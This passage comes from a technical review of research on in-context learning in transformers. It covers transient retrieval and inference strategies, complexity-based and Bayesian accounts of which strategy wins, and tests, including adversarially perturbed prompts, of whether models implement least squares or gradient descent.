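| Change to the prompt | Matching to an example | Hybrid strategy |
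|---|---|---|
| New labels, 0 and 1 | Correct | Chance |
| Correct label next to an unrelated picture | Chance | Correct |
| The two labels swapped | Follows the prompt | Follows training |
| Correct label missing | Fails | Fails |

Matching appeared first and dominated for a while. The hybrid gradually took over between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and both strategies were present during that period. By the end, the model picked the correct label 98.7% of the time when that label appeared next to an unrelated picture. When the correct label was missing, accuracy was 0.08%, compared with about 0.008% for random guessing, so the model had learned almost no purely memory-based strategy.

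In the final circuit, second-layer attention heads attend from the query to the correct label and copy that label to the output. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by setting how much attention each head gave to the two labels, and the output followed the attention almost perfectly.

### When one strategy helps another

The second layer does nearly the same job in matching as in the hybrid, so the two strategies share it. The first layer differs. In matching, each label's position takes in information from the picture before it, as in an induction head, while in the hybrid it mostly attends to itself.

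Singh and colleagues showed this by combining weights from different points in training. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the model barely changed their behaviour, except at the very beginning of training. When they froze the first layer at its weights from a given point, the model kept the strategy it had at that point, even as they updated the second layer to later versions.

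The shared layer also helps explain why matching appears at all. When the labels changed randomly from prompt to prompt, so only matching could work, a model trained from scratch went a long time without improving. It learned matching quickly if its second layer was copied from the end of normal training and kept fixed. Matching was therefore easier to learn when another strategy was also available.

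The borrowed layer had itself been through a matching stage, which could have affected the result, so Singh and colleagues trained another model on prompts that allowed only the hybrid. This model's second layer also made matching learnable when taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. Earlier versions had not learned enough, and later ones were probably too specialised. When they switched this model to normal prompts, matching appeared briefly if the hybrid was still developing, but never if it had fully formed.

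The hybrid strategy seems to help matching develop without getting help in return. Preventing the first layer from attending to the previous position blocked matching completely, but the hybrid developed at nearly the usual pace. So the hybrid, which is slower to develop, builds a part that matching needs and later displaces matching.

This conflicts with Nguyen and Reddy's assumption that the competing circuits are independent, which worked well for their model. That model keeps memory in the feed-forward block and copying in the attention layer, whereas the character model has no feed-forward blocks, so both strategies have to use attention. In the Markov chain models, the induction head and the task recognition head also share a part, but in their case it is the first layer. An induction head might therefore make bigram retrieval easier to learn later, but none of these experiments tested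 that.

### Making in-context learning last

Singh and colleagues summarised their explanation in a toy model that learns four vectors, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**:

loss = (‖**a***⊗**b***⊗**c*** − **a**⊗**b**⊗**c**‖² + μ) × ‖**d***⊗**b***⊗**c*** − **d**⊗**b**⊗**c**‖² + α‖**a**⊗**d**‖²

The starred vectors are the targets, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Matching uses **a**, **b** and **c**, and the hybrid uses **d**, **b** and **c**, where **b** and **c** represent the shared second layer. The last term penalises having both **a** and **d**, since the first layer can't easily support both strategies. The hybrid is slower to learn because **d** has 160 entries, while the other vectors have 20. The constant μ gives the hybrid a lower final loss.

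In simulations with μ = 0.1, **a** approached its target and then shrank back to zero, much as matching appeared and then disappeared in the transformer. The hybrid also got slightly worse for a short time when matching formed. Singh and colleagues then rechecked the transformer's loss curves and found the same small dip, which they had not noticed before. With μ = 0, the faster strategy won and stayed.

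This suggested that matching could be preserved by removing whatever makes it worse than the hybrid in the long run. In the original data, matching has to connect two different drawings of a character, while the hybrid connects a drawing to a label that never varies. Singh and colleagues therefore made the relevant example in the prompt identical to the query. Matching then appeared and persisted until the end of training, although the labels could still be memorized. They got a similar result with a 12-layer transformer in the setting of the 2023 experiments. Matching fades so slowly in that setting that even the ordinary run had not lost it completely, but the run with identical drawings showed no sign of decline.

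The account is less settled for models with feed-forward blocks. In a two-layer transformer with these blocks, trained with only five pictures per class, matching faded and then came back. Singh and colleagues used attention-only models for their main analysis because results like this make it hard to say which strategy is final.

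## Can the winning strategy be predicted from the data alone?

Wurgaft and colleagues try to predict which strategy will win from how well each one predicts the training data and how complicated it is, without examining how the circuits compete.

Ideal retrieval has the lowest training loss, so something other than loss must explain why models use counting, at least for a while. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that the explanation is simplicity. A counting program is short, whereas a retrieval program has to contain every training task.

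### Treating strategies as hypotheses

They describe a network's output as a weighted average of two predictions:

p = σ(η) p_M + (1 − σ(η)) p_G, with σ(η) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η))

Here p_M is the retrieval prediction and p_G is the inference prediction (the letters stand for "memorizing" and "generalizing"). The number η is the log-odds of retrieval over inference. At η = 0 both get equal weight, and at η = 2 retrieval gets a weight of 0.88.

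This resembles the blend that Park and colleagues fitted, but they estimated new weights for every number of tasks and every saved copy of the model. Wurgaft and colleagues instead use a formula for η with three fitted numbers, whereas estimating the weights separately would take more than 900 for many of the maps they studied.

The formula applies Bayes' rule to strategies instead of tasks, so η is the sum of an evidence term and a prior term. Because the loss is a negative log probability, a strategy whose average loss is lower by ΔL gains ΔL in log-odds with each unit of data. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the evidence term would therefore grow in proportion to n, the number of training steps.

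Neural networks learn less efficiently than that. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the loss at step k exceeds its final value by a power law, A/k^α. They add up these excesses and work out how many updates an ideal learner would need for the same total reduction. For α between 0 and 1, the sum grows as n^(1−α), so the evidence term is γ n^(1−α) ΔL, where γ collects the constants. With α = 0.5, four times as much training gives twice the evidence.

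For the prior, they assume that networks favor simple solutions, and give each strategy a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that carries it out. The exponent β allows for the fact that a program's length may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a transformer to implement. Putting the two terms together gives

η(n, D) = γ n^(1−α) ΔL(D) − log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

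ΔL is the average loss of inference minus that of retrieval on training sequences, and K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors. Early in training, the second term dominates and favors inference, unless the task list is so short that retrieval is no more complex than inference. The first term grows with n, so retrieval eventually overtakes inference.

### Measuring complexity with a file compressor

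No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper bound. For each predictor, Wurgaft and colleagues bundled the Python code with any stored data it needs, such as the table of urn proportions. They removed the comments, compressed the bundle with four standard programs and took the smallest file size.

The table makes K_M grow with D. Suppose both programs take 2,000 bits of code, and the table for 64 urns with 8 colors holds 512 numbers of 32 bits each. Then K_G is 2,000 and K_M is 18,384. With β = 1, the prior odds against retrieval would be 2^16,384 to 1, which would take an enormous amount of evidence to overturn. With β = 0.5, they would be about 2^91 to 1.

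Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's remaining parameters, α, β and γ, to the transformer's outputs on 80% of the combinations of D and n, and kept the other 20% for testing. They didn't use the weights, but they needed the outputs of trained networks, so this isn't a prediction from the data alone. The best value of β fell exponentially as they widened the feed-forward blocks. Larger networks therefore seem to penalize complexity less, which fits the earlier finding that extra width can favor retrieval.

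### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, linear regression and classification, varying the prompt length, the task dimension and the network width. They produced 72 maps, each from 11 training runs.

| Setting | Measure of agreement with the transformer's outputs | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² | 0.97 |
| Classification | Agreement | 0.92 |
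| Urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 |

These scores are high given that only three numbers were fitted, but they measure different things. A rank correlation, for example, measures only whether two sets of predictions come in the same order, so it could be high even if the probabilities in one set are consistently too close to uniform.

They also compared σ(η) with a direct measure of where each network lay between the two predictors:

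relative distance = ½ × [1 + (d(model, inference) − d(model, retrieval)) / d(inference, retrieval)]

Here d is a distance between outputs. The result is 0 if the model matches inference exactly and 1 if it matches retrieval. This result was not used in fitting, but its correlation with σ(η) was 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without α, the formula predicted that the model would move to retrieval far too quickly, and without β, it penalized complexity much too heavily.

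The urn results also show that transience can occur without an induction head. Wurgaft and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, which has no induction head, and it still moved from inference to retrieval.

The complexity measure is the weakest part of the account. In three classification conditions with 16-dimensional items, the two predictors had similar losses and similar compressed sizes when D was low, so the formula gave neither much advantage. The transformers, however, clearly favored retrieval. Remembering a few items is apparently much simpler for a transformer than finding and copying a match, even if the Python programs are about equally long. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the inference program by five in these three conditions, which largely corrected the mismatch.

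The formula also doesn't cover early training, when the network matches neither predictor. The scores come from sequences produced by training tasks, where the two strategies differ least. Wurgaft and colleagues leave extending the model to new tasks for future work. The next section discusses whether any such fit reveals a network's internal mechanism.

### Time to transience

Setting η to zero gives the training step at which retrieval and inference have equal weight:

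n* = [log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

More tasks delay this point in two ways. They make retrieval more complex, which raises the numerator, and they reduce its advantage in loss, which lowers the denominator. For urns with 8 colors and prompts of 128 draws, learning the proportions of an unknown urn adds about 9 nats to an inference strategy's loss over the whole sequence. Identifying one of D known urns adds roughly log D nats to retrieval's loss. Retrieval's advantage is therefore about 5 nats per sequence with 64 urns and about 3 with 512. The exponent 1/(1−α), which is greater than 1, magnifies both effects.

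The formula predicts that n* grows faster than D, and Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this for urns. They trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, on 256 urns for 2 million and on 512 urns for 10 million, with a learning rate that fell over time. The last two crossovers didn't fit the formula's curve, because the networks moved towards retrieval more slowly than it predicts.

In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, a similar time grew only as D^0.47. They measured when a model came closest to ridge regression and started to move away from it, whereas n* marks the point halfway to retrieval. Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict this result, because a network could start to move away fairly early and still take a very long time to reach the halfway point.

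### A similar trade-off from singular learning theory

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) arrives at a similar trade-off using a different approach, singular learning theory. This branch of statistics deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings compute the same function.

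Imagine that Bayes' rule, rather than gradient descent, chose the weights. After m data points, the posterior probability of the region around a solution would depend mainly on its loss ℓ and a number λ, the local learning coefficient:

−log(weight of the region) ≈ m ℓ + λ log m

The coefficient λ works like a count of effective parameters. If many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, the solution occupies a large region and λ is small. Subtracting the expressions for the two solutions gives the log-odds of retrieval over ridge regression, which is the inference strategy here:

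log-odds ≈ m (ℓ_G − ℓ_M) − (λ_M − λ_G) log m

Suppose that retrieval has a loss 0.01 lower than the competing strategy and a complexity coefficient 20 higher. The log-odds of retrieval then turn positive at about 20,000 data points. If adding tasks halves the loss advantage and doubles the complexity difference, the crossover moves to about 91,000 data points.

Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on between 1 and 32,768 regression vectors. Networks trained on up to 128 vectors finished training close to retrieval, those trained on 182 or 256 finished in between retrieval and ridge regression, and those trained on 362 or more finished close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 vectors, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it.

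To follow these changes without assuming either formula, Carroll and colleagues recorded every saved model's predictions on the same 512 prompts and looked for the main directions in which the predictions varied. The second direction separated retrieval from ridge regression. As the number of vectors rose towards the threshold, the networks took a wider detour past ridge regression before reaching retrieval. The first two directions captured only 27.5% of the variation, and this method can produce curved paths even from random walks, so they trusted the detours only because the error on new tasks changed direction at the same points.

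They estimated λ by making small random changes to the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rose. As the theory requires, λ for retrieval increased with the number of vectors and passed the value for ridge regression at around the number where transience began. But it stopped rising above 32 vectors, which they had not expected. One possible reason is that the trained networks only approximate retrieval.

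Unlike the size of a compressed program, λ depends on the architecture, so it should be a better guide to which strategies are simple for a transformer. But only a trained network has a λ. Above the threshold, no network ends up doing retrieval, so Carroll and colleagues had no obvious way to measure λ for that strategy. Their explanation therefore gives the direction of each effect but doesn't predict the step at which a network will switch.

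### Deriving the scales without fitting

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, used V, D and L to derive how much data each strategy needs, without fitting anything to trained networks. They studied the urn problem with D topics in place of urns and documents of L symbols in place of sequences. The main difference is that the network trains repeatedly on a finite collection of S documents.

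A retrieval strategy has to learn the topics from this collection. Each topic has V − 1 free probabilities and supplies about SL/D of the training symbols. Estimating a distribution over V symbols from m draws costs about (V − 1)/(2m) nats of extra loss per prediction. Replacing m with SL/D gives

excess loss ≈ D(V − 1) / (2SL)

This assumes that the learner can tell which documents share a topic. Cagnetta and Christensen also derived the result without that assumption, for a Bayesian learner that knows V and D but none of the topics. The collection's information about the topics grows as ½D(V − 1) log S, so one more document adds about D(V − 1)/(2S) nats. Dividing by L gives the same excess per symbol. No learner given the same documents can do better on average over random topics.

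The formula implies that specialization depends on SL/(DV), the ratio of training symbols to numbers the model must learn. Specialization should begin when this ratio is around 1.

Inference doesn't require learning the topics, but the network still has to learn how to turn symbol counts into predictions. Apart from a final normalization, the add-one rule is linear in the counts, and a general linear map from V counts to V predictions has about V² parameters. Estimating them costs about V²/(2SL) nats. The benefit of using the prompt is G, the average information that it gives about the next symbol. Inference becomes worthwhile once the benefit exceeds the cost, at about

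S = V² / (2LG)

documents. D doesn't appear in this formula, so a longer list of topics postpones specialization without delaying inference. Inference should clearly come first when D is much larger than V/(2G).

With V = 32, D = 512 and L = 128, G is about 0.23 nats. Inference should become available after about 17 documents. The number of topics is well above V/(2G), which is about 70. Specialization should begin at around 512 × 32 / 128 = 128 documents. With 1,280 documents, the specialized learner's excess loss is 512 × 31 / (2 × 1,280 × 128), or about 0.048 nats.

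The figure of 128 is only a rough scale, because the excess-loss formula holds for large S. At 128 documents the formula gives 0.48 nats, which is more than the loss from guessing uniformly, about 0.36 nats above ideal retrieval. The add-one rule is about 0.13 nats above ideal retrieval. Taken at face value, the formula puts the specialized learner ahead of the add-one rule from about 500 documents, and the learner is clearly ahead by 1,280.

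Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers with many combinations of V, D and S. They scaled the loss on the training topics so that a uniform guess scored 1 and ideal retrieval scored 0. The results for different V and D formed separate curves when plotted against S, but fell onto a single curve when plotted against SL/(DV). The tail of this curve declined in inverse proportion to that ratio, as predicted. The curves for documents of 128, 256 and 512 symbols also coincided.

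The loss on new topics supported the other half of the theory. Its early fall didn't depend on D, and the curves for different V lined up once the researchers divided the amount of data by V²/G. With more data, this loss rose again at around SL = DV, as the networks specialized.

This account is the best of the three as a prediction from data, because its calculation has no free parameters and yet closely matches trained networks, which is unusual. However, for every combination of V, D, L and S, Cagnetta and Christensen searched for the width, batch size, learning rate and training time that gave the lowest loss on fresh documents from the training topics, and they stopped each run at its best point. The theory therefore predicts what a well-tuned network can learn from a given collection, and a particular network on a fixed schedule may do worse.

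The two scales also come from different idealized learners. The Bayesian learner in the specialization argument starts with the correct model of how topics are drawn, so it could count correctly from the first document. The delay before inference comes from a learner that has to learn the counting rule. Cagnetta and Christensen don't prove that a transformer behaves like the second learner, so the support for the V²/(2LG) scale is mainly experimental.

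### Does inference always fade?

Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that transience is inevitable as the collection grows, unless limited parameters or training keep the network from specializing. They argue that a sufficiently expressive and well-trained network must approach the predictor with the lowest loss, which for a finite list of topics is retrieval. The Bayesian argument of Carroll and colleagues supports the same conclusion, because any fixed advantage in loss, multiplied by m, eventually exceeds log m.

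In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the delay n* is finite whenever retrieval has some advantage in loss. As the list of tasks becomes denser, the two predictors become more alike, ΔL approaches zero, and n* can become arbitrarily large. A network might then keep handling new tasks for as long as anyone trains it. A finite n* also depends on the power law continuing with α below 1. If α were above 1, the total evidence would level off, and the switch might never come.

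For Gibson and colleagues, retrieval never replaces inference above a capacity threshold, which they put at roughly 7,000 chains for their network.

| Answer | What increases | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable | Number of different training sequences | The task list; the network's size can change to suit the data |
| Delayed, possibly without limit | Training steps, with new sequences at each step | The task list and the network |
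| Absent above a threshold | Training steps, with new sequences at each step | A network too small to store the longer lists |

A network can see enough data to specialize long before it has trained long enough to do so. With 256 urns of 8 colors and prompts of 128 draws, Cagnetta and Christensen's scale for specialization is 16 sequences. Wurgaft and colleagues used 64 sequences in each training step, so their network passed this scale in the first step. By a stricter criterion, a specialized learner should overtake counting after about four steps. Yet Wurgaft and colleagues planned 2 million steps for the switch from counting to specialization. Almost all of that time must have gone into optimization, which the theory of data requirements leaves out.

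The capacity threshold is compatible with the claim that transience is inevitable except in limited networks. Gibson and colleagues kept the width at 64, whereas Cagnetta and Christensen let it vary up to 512, and their best networks became wider as the number of topics grew. A threshold that rises with width wouldn't appear in an experiment where the network is widened whenever it needs more capacity.

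Experiments at high diversity are harder to interpret. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the regression threshold found by Raventós and colleagues does not rule out a later switch. In Wurgaft and colleagues' regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both predictors, but faster towards retrieval, so the relative distance kept rising for all 100,000 steps. They think these networks would eventually switch, though perhaps only after very long training.

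The drift may also stop partway. With a constant learning rate, the relative distance often leveled off before reaching 1, although the formula predicts complete retrieval. Lowering the rate during training brought some runs closer to the prediction, but not reliably. One regression run with 500 warm-up steps followed the predicted path, but a similar run with 5,000 did not.

Carroll and colleagues considered why their networks kept using ridge regression with lists of 362 or more vectors, contrary to the Bayesian prediction. Limited capacity is one possible explanation, since smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, but 362 vectors contain only 2,896 numbers and the network has 2.65 million parameters. Too little training is another, but the networks near the threshold that stopped using ridge regression did this well before training ended, so networks with slightly longer lists should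 also have had time to switch.

Carroll and colleagues also suggest that the networks may lose the ability to change. Estimates of λ fell late in training in all their models, and the threshold roughly coincided with the start of this decline. Earlier work on similar networks found that many weights collapsed towards zero at that stage, which could make a new strategy hard to learn. The remaining possibility is that gradient descent doesn't fully follow the Bayesian trade-off. They reached no firm conclusion.

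## What does a close behavioural fit show, and what does it leave open?

Suppose a formula reproduces a model's outputs on a thousand prompts, with an error of about 0.01 in each probability. The formula might still fail on other kinds of prompt. A different formula that nobody tried might fit just as well, and the model might compute the same numbers in a different way.

A simple example is linear regression with one hidden number w and noise-free data y = wx. Least squares estimates w by dividing the average of xy by the average of x². Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that reduces the squared error. If it starts at zero and takes one step of size 1, its estimate is the average of xy. When the inputs come from a standard normal distribution, the average of x² in a long prompt is close to 1, so the two methods agree on almost every such prompt.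 Doubling the inputs makes their estimates differ. If w = 2, least squares still gives 2, but the gradient step gives about 8.

Some agreement is also unsurprising because training pushes a model's predictions towards the best possible ones for the training data. Two networks that train well must therefore give similar outputs on such data, however they compute them. If the formula under test is the best possible predictor, a close match mostly shows that training succeeded. A match with a worse formula is more informative, because there are many ways to fall short of the best prediction. For example, some models match bigram inference very closely, even though it isn't the best predictor for a fixed list of chains.

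### When two formulas nearly agree

Gibson and colleagues compared their Markov chain models with each formula at every position of sequences up to 256 symbols long. Half of the sequences came from training chains and half from new ones. Early in training, models trained on many chains resembled both unigram formulas, since both formulas are close to a uniform guess.

A symbol's long-run share is a weighted average of its entries in the ten rows of the transition matrix, so it varies much less than the individual entries do. By a rough calculation, typical shares are 0.10 ± 0.03 and typical entries are 0.10 ± 0.09. This puts the long-run shares about 0.04 nats from uniform in KL divergence, compared with 0.37 for a typical row.

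Unigram retrieval predicts with whole rows, but at first it averages many of them. With 1,024 training chains, roughly 30 are still plausible after 128 symbols, and the average of 30 random rows is also nearly uniform. By 400 symbols, usually only one or two chains are still plausible, so retrieval predicts with uneven rows and the two formulas are easy to tell apart. With 64 training chains, they can be told apart much sooner, because only about two chains are still plausible after 128 symbols.

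This overlap explains only part of the disagreement over whether models of middling diversity start with retrieval or with unigram inference. The two unigram formulas overlap most at high diversity, and Park and colleagues' 400-symbol prompts should distinguish them well at 64 chains. Only their test for a pull towards the training chains suggested retrieval, and their fitted blend matches Gibson and colleagues' finding.

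So the disagreement is mainly between two measurements in the same paper. This may be because the retrieval test detects any bias towards the training chains, while the blend identifies the formula with the largest share. If a model's outputs were 80% unigram inference and 20% unigram retrieval, the test could label the model as retrieval and the blend could label it as inference, and both measurements would be correct.

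Similar formulas also make fitted weights unreliable. Moving a share s of the weight from one formula to another changes the blend by s times the difference between their predictions. At the best fit, this raises the squared error by

s² × (squared distance between the two formulas)

If the formulas are a squared distance of 0.004 apart, moving half the total weight from one to the other adds only 0.001 to the error, about as much as Park and colleagues' fits already leave in most settings. Very different weights would then fit almost equally well.

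Park and colleagues met a mild version of this problem with one of the formulas they dropped. The formula uses symbol counts to identify a training chain, then predicts from the long-run share of each symbol in that chain. They found that its contribution was small and overlapped with that of unigram inference, especially when there were many training chains. With enough training chains, almost any histogram of symbols will resemble the long-run shares of one of them, so looking up those shares gives nearly the same prediction as counting the symbols.

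### One circuit can look like two algorithms

A single induction head with moderate attention can produce a blend of 50% unigram inference and 50% bigram inference, so a close fit to that blend does not show that the model contains a circuit for each and adds their outputs.

Consider the prompt A A B A A again, and suppose that the first layer copies the previous symbol perfectly. The second layer gives each position that follows an A a weight of e^β, and every other position a weight of 1. The three matching positions hold A, B and A, and the other two hold A and A, so the head predicts A with probability

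(2e^β + 2) / (3e^β + 2)

At β = 0, this is the unigram answer, 0.80. At very large β, it is the bigram answer, which is the observed transition frequency, 0.67. At β = 1, it is 0.73, which is 51% of the way from the unigram answer to the bigram answer. A fit would therefore give the unigram and bigram algorithms about half the weight each, although there is only one circuit and it isn't fully developed.

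The weights also depend on the data. In a long prompt with ten equally common symbols, only about one position in ten matches, so the same head with β = 1 would look like 15% bigram inference and 85% unigram inference.

Alternatively, a model might switch algorithms from prompt to prompt. If it used one formula for half the prompts and another for the rest, the best fixed blend would again be half and half, but its prediction for every prompt would be off by half the distance between the formulas. Its squared error would therefore be a quarter of the squared distance between them. For bigram inference and bigram retrieval on training chains, the squared distance is 0.016, so the error would be 0.004, close to what Park and colleagues found between phases. Their fits therefore can't rule out switching in the settings where models appear to mix algorithms.

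Park and colleagues also take the attention maps as evidence that the model uses both algorithms while it changes from one to the other. They averaged the maps from before and after the change, and the result correlated strongly with the maps recorded during it. But attention heads that were gradually changing from one behaviour to the other would also have intermediate maps, so we can't tell from the maps how many circuits there are.

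A weight of zero is also ambiguous, because a model can contain a circuit that doesn't affect its outputs. Park and colleagues suggest that the circuit for bigram inference might survive, unused, after the model switches to bigram retrieval. They also wonder whether the circuit forms in models trained on only a few chains, without ever affecting the outputs. Fitting the outputs can't settle either question.

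### Predicting what the fit did not use

A fit is much better evidence when it predicts something that wasn't used in the fitting. Park and colleagues fitted their mixing weights using only prompts from training chains. For each saved copy of the model, they then applied the same weights to the four formulas' predictions on new chains and compared the resulting error with the model's actual error.

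This is a demanding test because the formulas differ much more on new chains. In the earlier two-chain example, both bigram formulas give about 0.80 after a long prompt from chain 1 that ends in A, so almost any weighting of the two fits. On that example's new chain, they give 0.70 and 0.80, so a mistake in the weights would increase the error.

For the model trained on 64 chains, the blend predicted both the sudden improvement on new chains when bigram inference appeared and the slow decline as bigram retrieval replaced it. Park and colleagues repeated the test on a model trained on 128 chains with learned position vectors. The blend correctly predicted that the arrival of bigram inference would hardly change this model's error on training chains but would sharply reduce its error on new ones.

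This makes it hard to dismiss the four formulas as a flexible description that happens to fit the training chains. The held-out test by Wurgaft and colleagues is weaker evidence against that possibility, because the held-out settings lay among the fitted ones.

The blend slightly overestimated the error on new chains. If models adjust their mixture from prompt to prompt, as Park and colleagues suspect, the fit included the right strategies but was wrong to combine them with fixed weights. The test still covers only outputs, so any other computation that gave the same probabilities on new chains would also pass.

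### Least squares, ridge regression or gradient descent?

The longest-running dispute over this kind of evidence is about linear regression. In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on prompts of input–output pairs and found that the models predicted new outputs about as accurately as least squares.

In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues trained transformers on a similar task and considered several textbook methods, including least squares and ridge regression. The best match seems to have depended on model size and prompt length. According to the summary in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators* (2024), medium-sized models with moderately long prompts behaved like ridge regression, while large models with more examples than dimensions came close to least squares.

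Johannes von Oswald and colleagues looked at the weights as well as the outputs. They studied linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step that normally turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. After one gradient step from zero, the prediction for a new input **x**_q is

(η/N) Σ_i y_i (**x**_i·**x**_q)

where N is the number of examples and η is the step size. A linear attention layer can compute this directly. The new input supplies the query, each **x**_i supplies a key and each y_i supplies a value. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote down weights that do this, then found that training a linear attention layer led to nearly the same weights.

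This is much stronger evidence than matching outputs, but it concerns a simplified network.

A match with least squares is limited evidence about which algorithm a model implements. In the setup that Garg and colleagues used, inputs have 20 dimensions and outputs contain no noise, so once the prompt has 20 independent examples, only one weight vector fits them all. Least squares finds that vector, and so does any other exact method, including gradient descent with enough steps. With that many examples, the match shows only that the model gives the right answer.

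### Does each layer perform one step?

Iterative methods differ in how quickly they approach the answer. If each layer of a transformer performs one step of such a method, the error should fall with depth at that method's rate.

Suppose we want to find 1/a without dividing, and z is the current guess. The error is e = 1 − az. Gradient descent multiplies this error by a constant at each step, here 0.5. Newton's method, which also accounts for how the slope changes, replaces z with z(2 − az), so the new error is e².

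| Steps | Error with gradient descent | Error with Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.000015 |

In 2023, Fu and colleagues reported that transformers improve faster with added layers than gradient descent does with added steps, and suggested that the models might be learning a higher-order method such as Newton's. Earlier comparisons with gradient descent had not tested such methods.

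Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, repeated the depth comparison with much larger models. They trained transformers of up to 64 layers on problems with 20 noise-free equations in five unknowns. As layers were added, the error again fell faster at first than it would under gradient descent. Then the improvement slowed, and 32 and 64 layers gave nearly the same error. The best squared error was about 10⁻⁸, almost a million times the error that gradient descent reaches when it runs until rounding error stops it.

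Neither gradient descent nor Newton's method should stall so early, but an approximate version of either might if every step contained small errors. Liu and colleagues found a likely source of such errors. Both methods need many multiplications, and transformers are bad at precise multiplication. A two-layer transformer could copy numbers or apply a linear transformation with a squared error below 10⁻⁸, but an eight-layer transformer trained only to multiply pairs of numbers still had an error of around 10⁻⁶. Liu and colleagues also proved that a single softmax attention layer with one head can't square every input exactly.

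The plateau is therefore good evidence against a precise version of either method, but weaker evidence against a rough one.

### Changing the scale of the targets

Liu and colleagues also trained a 12-layer transformer on hidden vectors of one typical size, then tested it on larger ones. They kept the properties of the input matrix that determine how fast gradient descent converges, so only the scale of the hidden vectors and the targets differed. When the scale increased tenfold, the transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸, while gradient descent with a fixed number of steps kept roughly the same precision.

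This test also counts against least squares, ridge regression and the Newton method for least squares. In all three, as in gradient descent from zero, the estimate is proportional to the targets. If the targets and the hidden vector become ten times larger, the estimate and its error do too, so the squared error grows by a factor of 100. Apart from rounding, a factor of 10⁸ is incompatible with all four algorithms, so the model can't have been carrying out any of them accurately at the larger scale.

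The transformer might still have run gradient descent approximately at the smaller scale. A network's nonlinear parts could approximate multiplication over the range of numbers in the training data but fail to do so outside it. Liu and colleagues expect a numerical algorithm to work on a broad range of problems, and by that standard the transformer hasn't learned one. Someone with a looser standard could say it runs gradient descent over a limited range. But that claim is harder to test with outputs, because the methods' outputs often agree within the training range.

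Other networks came much closer to the stricter standard. Liu and colleagues replaced softmax attention with layers that only add and multiply, and trained these networks to perform a single gradient descent step very precisely. When they applied one such network repeatedly, the squared error fell to about 10⁻¹³. The loss of accuracy on rescaled targets was also 10,000 times smaller than the transformer's. The standard transformer therefore didn't fail because the test was too strict for any trained network to pass.

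### Perturbed prompts

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) compared methods by changing a few examples in a prompt to force a model to output a number they chose. If two models compute the same function, a prompt that forces one to output that number will also force the other to output it.

For a one-layer linear transformer, the attack can be calculated exactly, and altering one example is enough to produce any output. Ignoring constant factors, the prediction is the average of y_i (**x**_i·**x**_q) over the examples. Suppose there are 40 examples, 39 of them together contribute 1.5 to the prediction, and the attacker wants an output of 5. If the last example's input has a product of 4 with **x**_q, its label must satisfy 4y/40 = 3.5, so y = 35.

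Although the attacks were derived from a theoretical solution, they worked almost perfectly on linear transformers trained in the ordinary way. The gradient descent account had correctly predicted how these networks would respond to very unusual prompts, which is far more convincing evidence for it than a match on ordinary prompts.

The same attacks made the predictions of GPT-2 style transformers much worse, but they didn't produce the numbers the attackers had chosen, regardless of the model's depth. This is strong evidence that these transformers don't perform one gradient step. It doesn't rule out several steps, since a prompt designed to mislead a one-step method would generally affect a multi-step method differently.

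To test the least squares account, Anwar and colleagues built attacks in both directions. They set the target output to

(1 − α) × (the correct answer) + α × (the answer for an unrelated vector)

so that a larger α meant a less plausible target. Then they altered the inputs of some examples to push either least squares or the transformer towards it, and measured how far apart the two predictions were on the altered prompt.

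The difference grew with α in both directions. Prompts built to mislead least squares led to similar predictions from some but not all kinds of transformer. Prompts built to mislead a transformer produced much larger differences. The transformers therefore seem to share some weaknesses with least squares and to have others of their own.

Attacks on the labels hint at another difference between the trained model and least squares. The least squares prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so a large enough change to one label can normally move it to any value. Attackers usually had to change several labels to control a GPT-2 style model's prediction, but their step-by-step search may have missed attacks that needed only one.

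Anwar and colleagues trained eight-layer models normally for 500,000 steps, then for another 100,000 steps on prompts with altered inputs. The models became much harder to mislead, while their accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed. Training against attacks on three examples also gave considerable protection against attacks on seven. Least squares has no such protection, so a close match on ordinary prompts would not reveal this large difference in behaviour.

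An important objection to this kind of test is that attackers search for the prompts on which a model behaves worst, so even a good approximation to least squares might fail badly on them. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't examine the models' internals, so they can't say whether the differences come from separate algorithms or from different ways of implementing the same one.

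### Solving for the line directly

Fitting a straight line with one input doesn't require an iterative method. With x̄ and ȳ as the averages of the examples, V as the variance of their inputs and C as the covariance of inputs and outputs, the least squares prediction at a new input u is

ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

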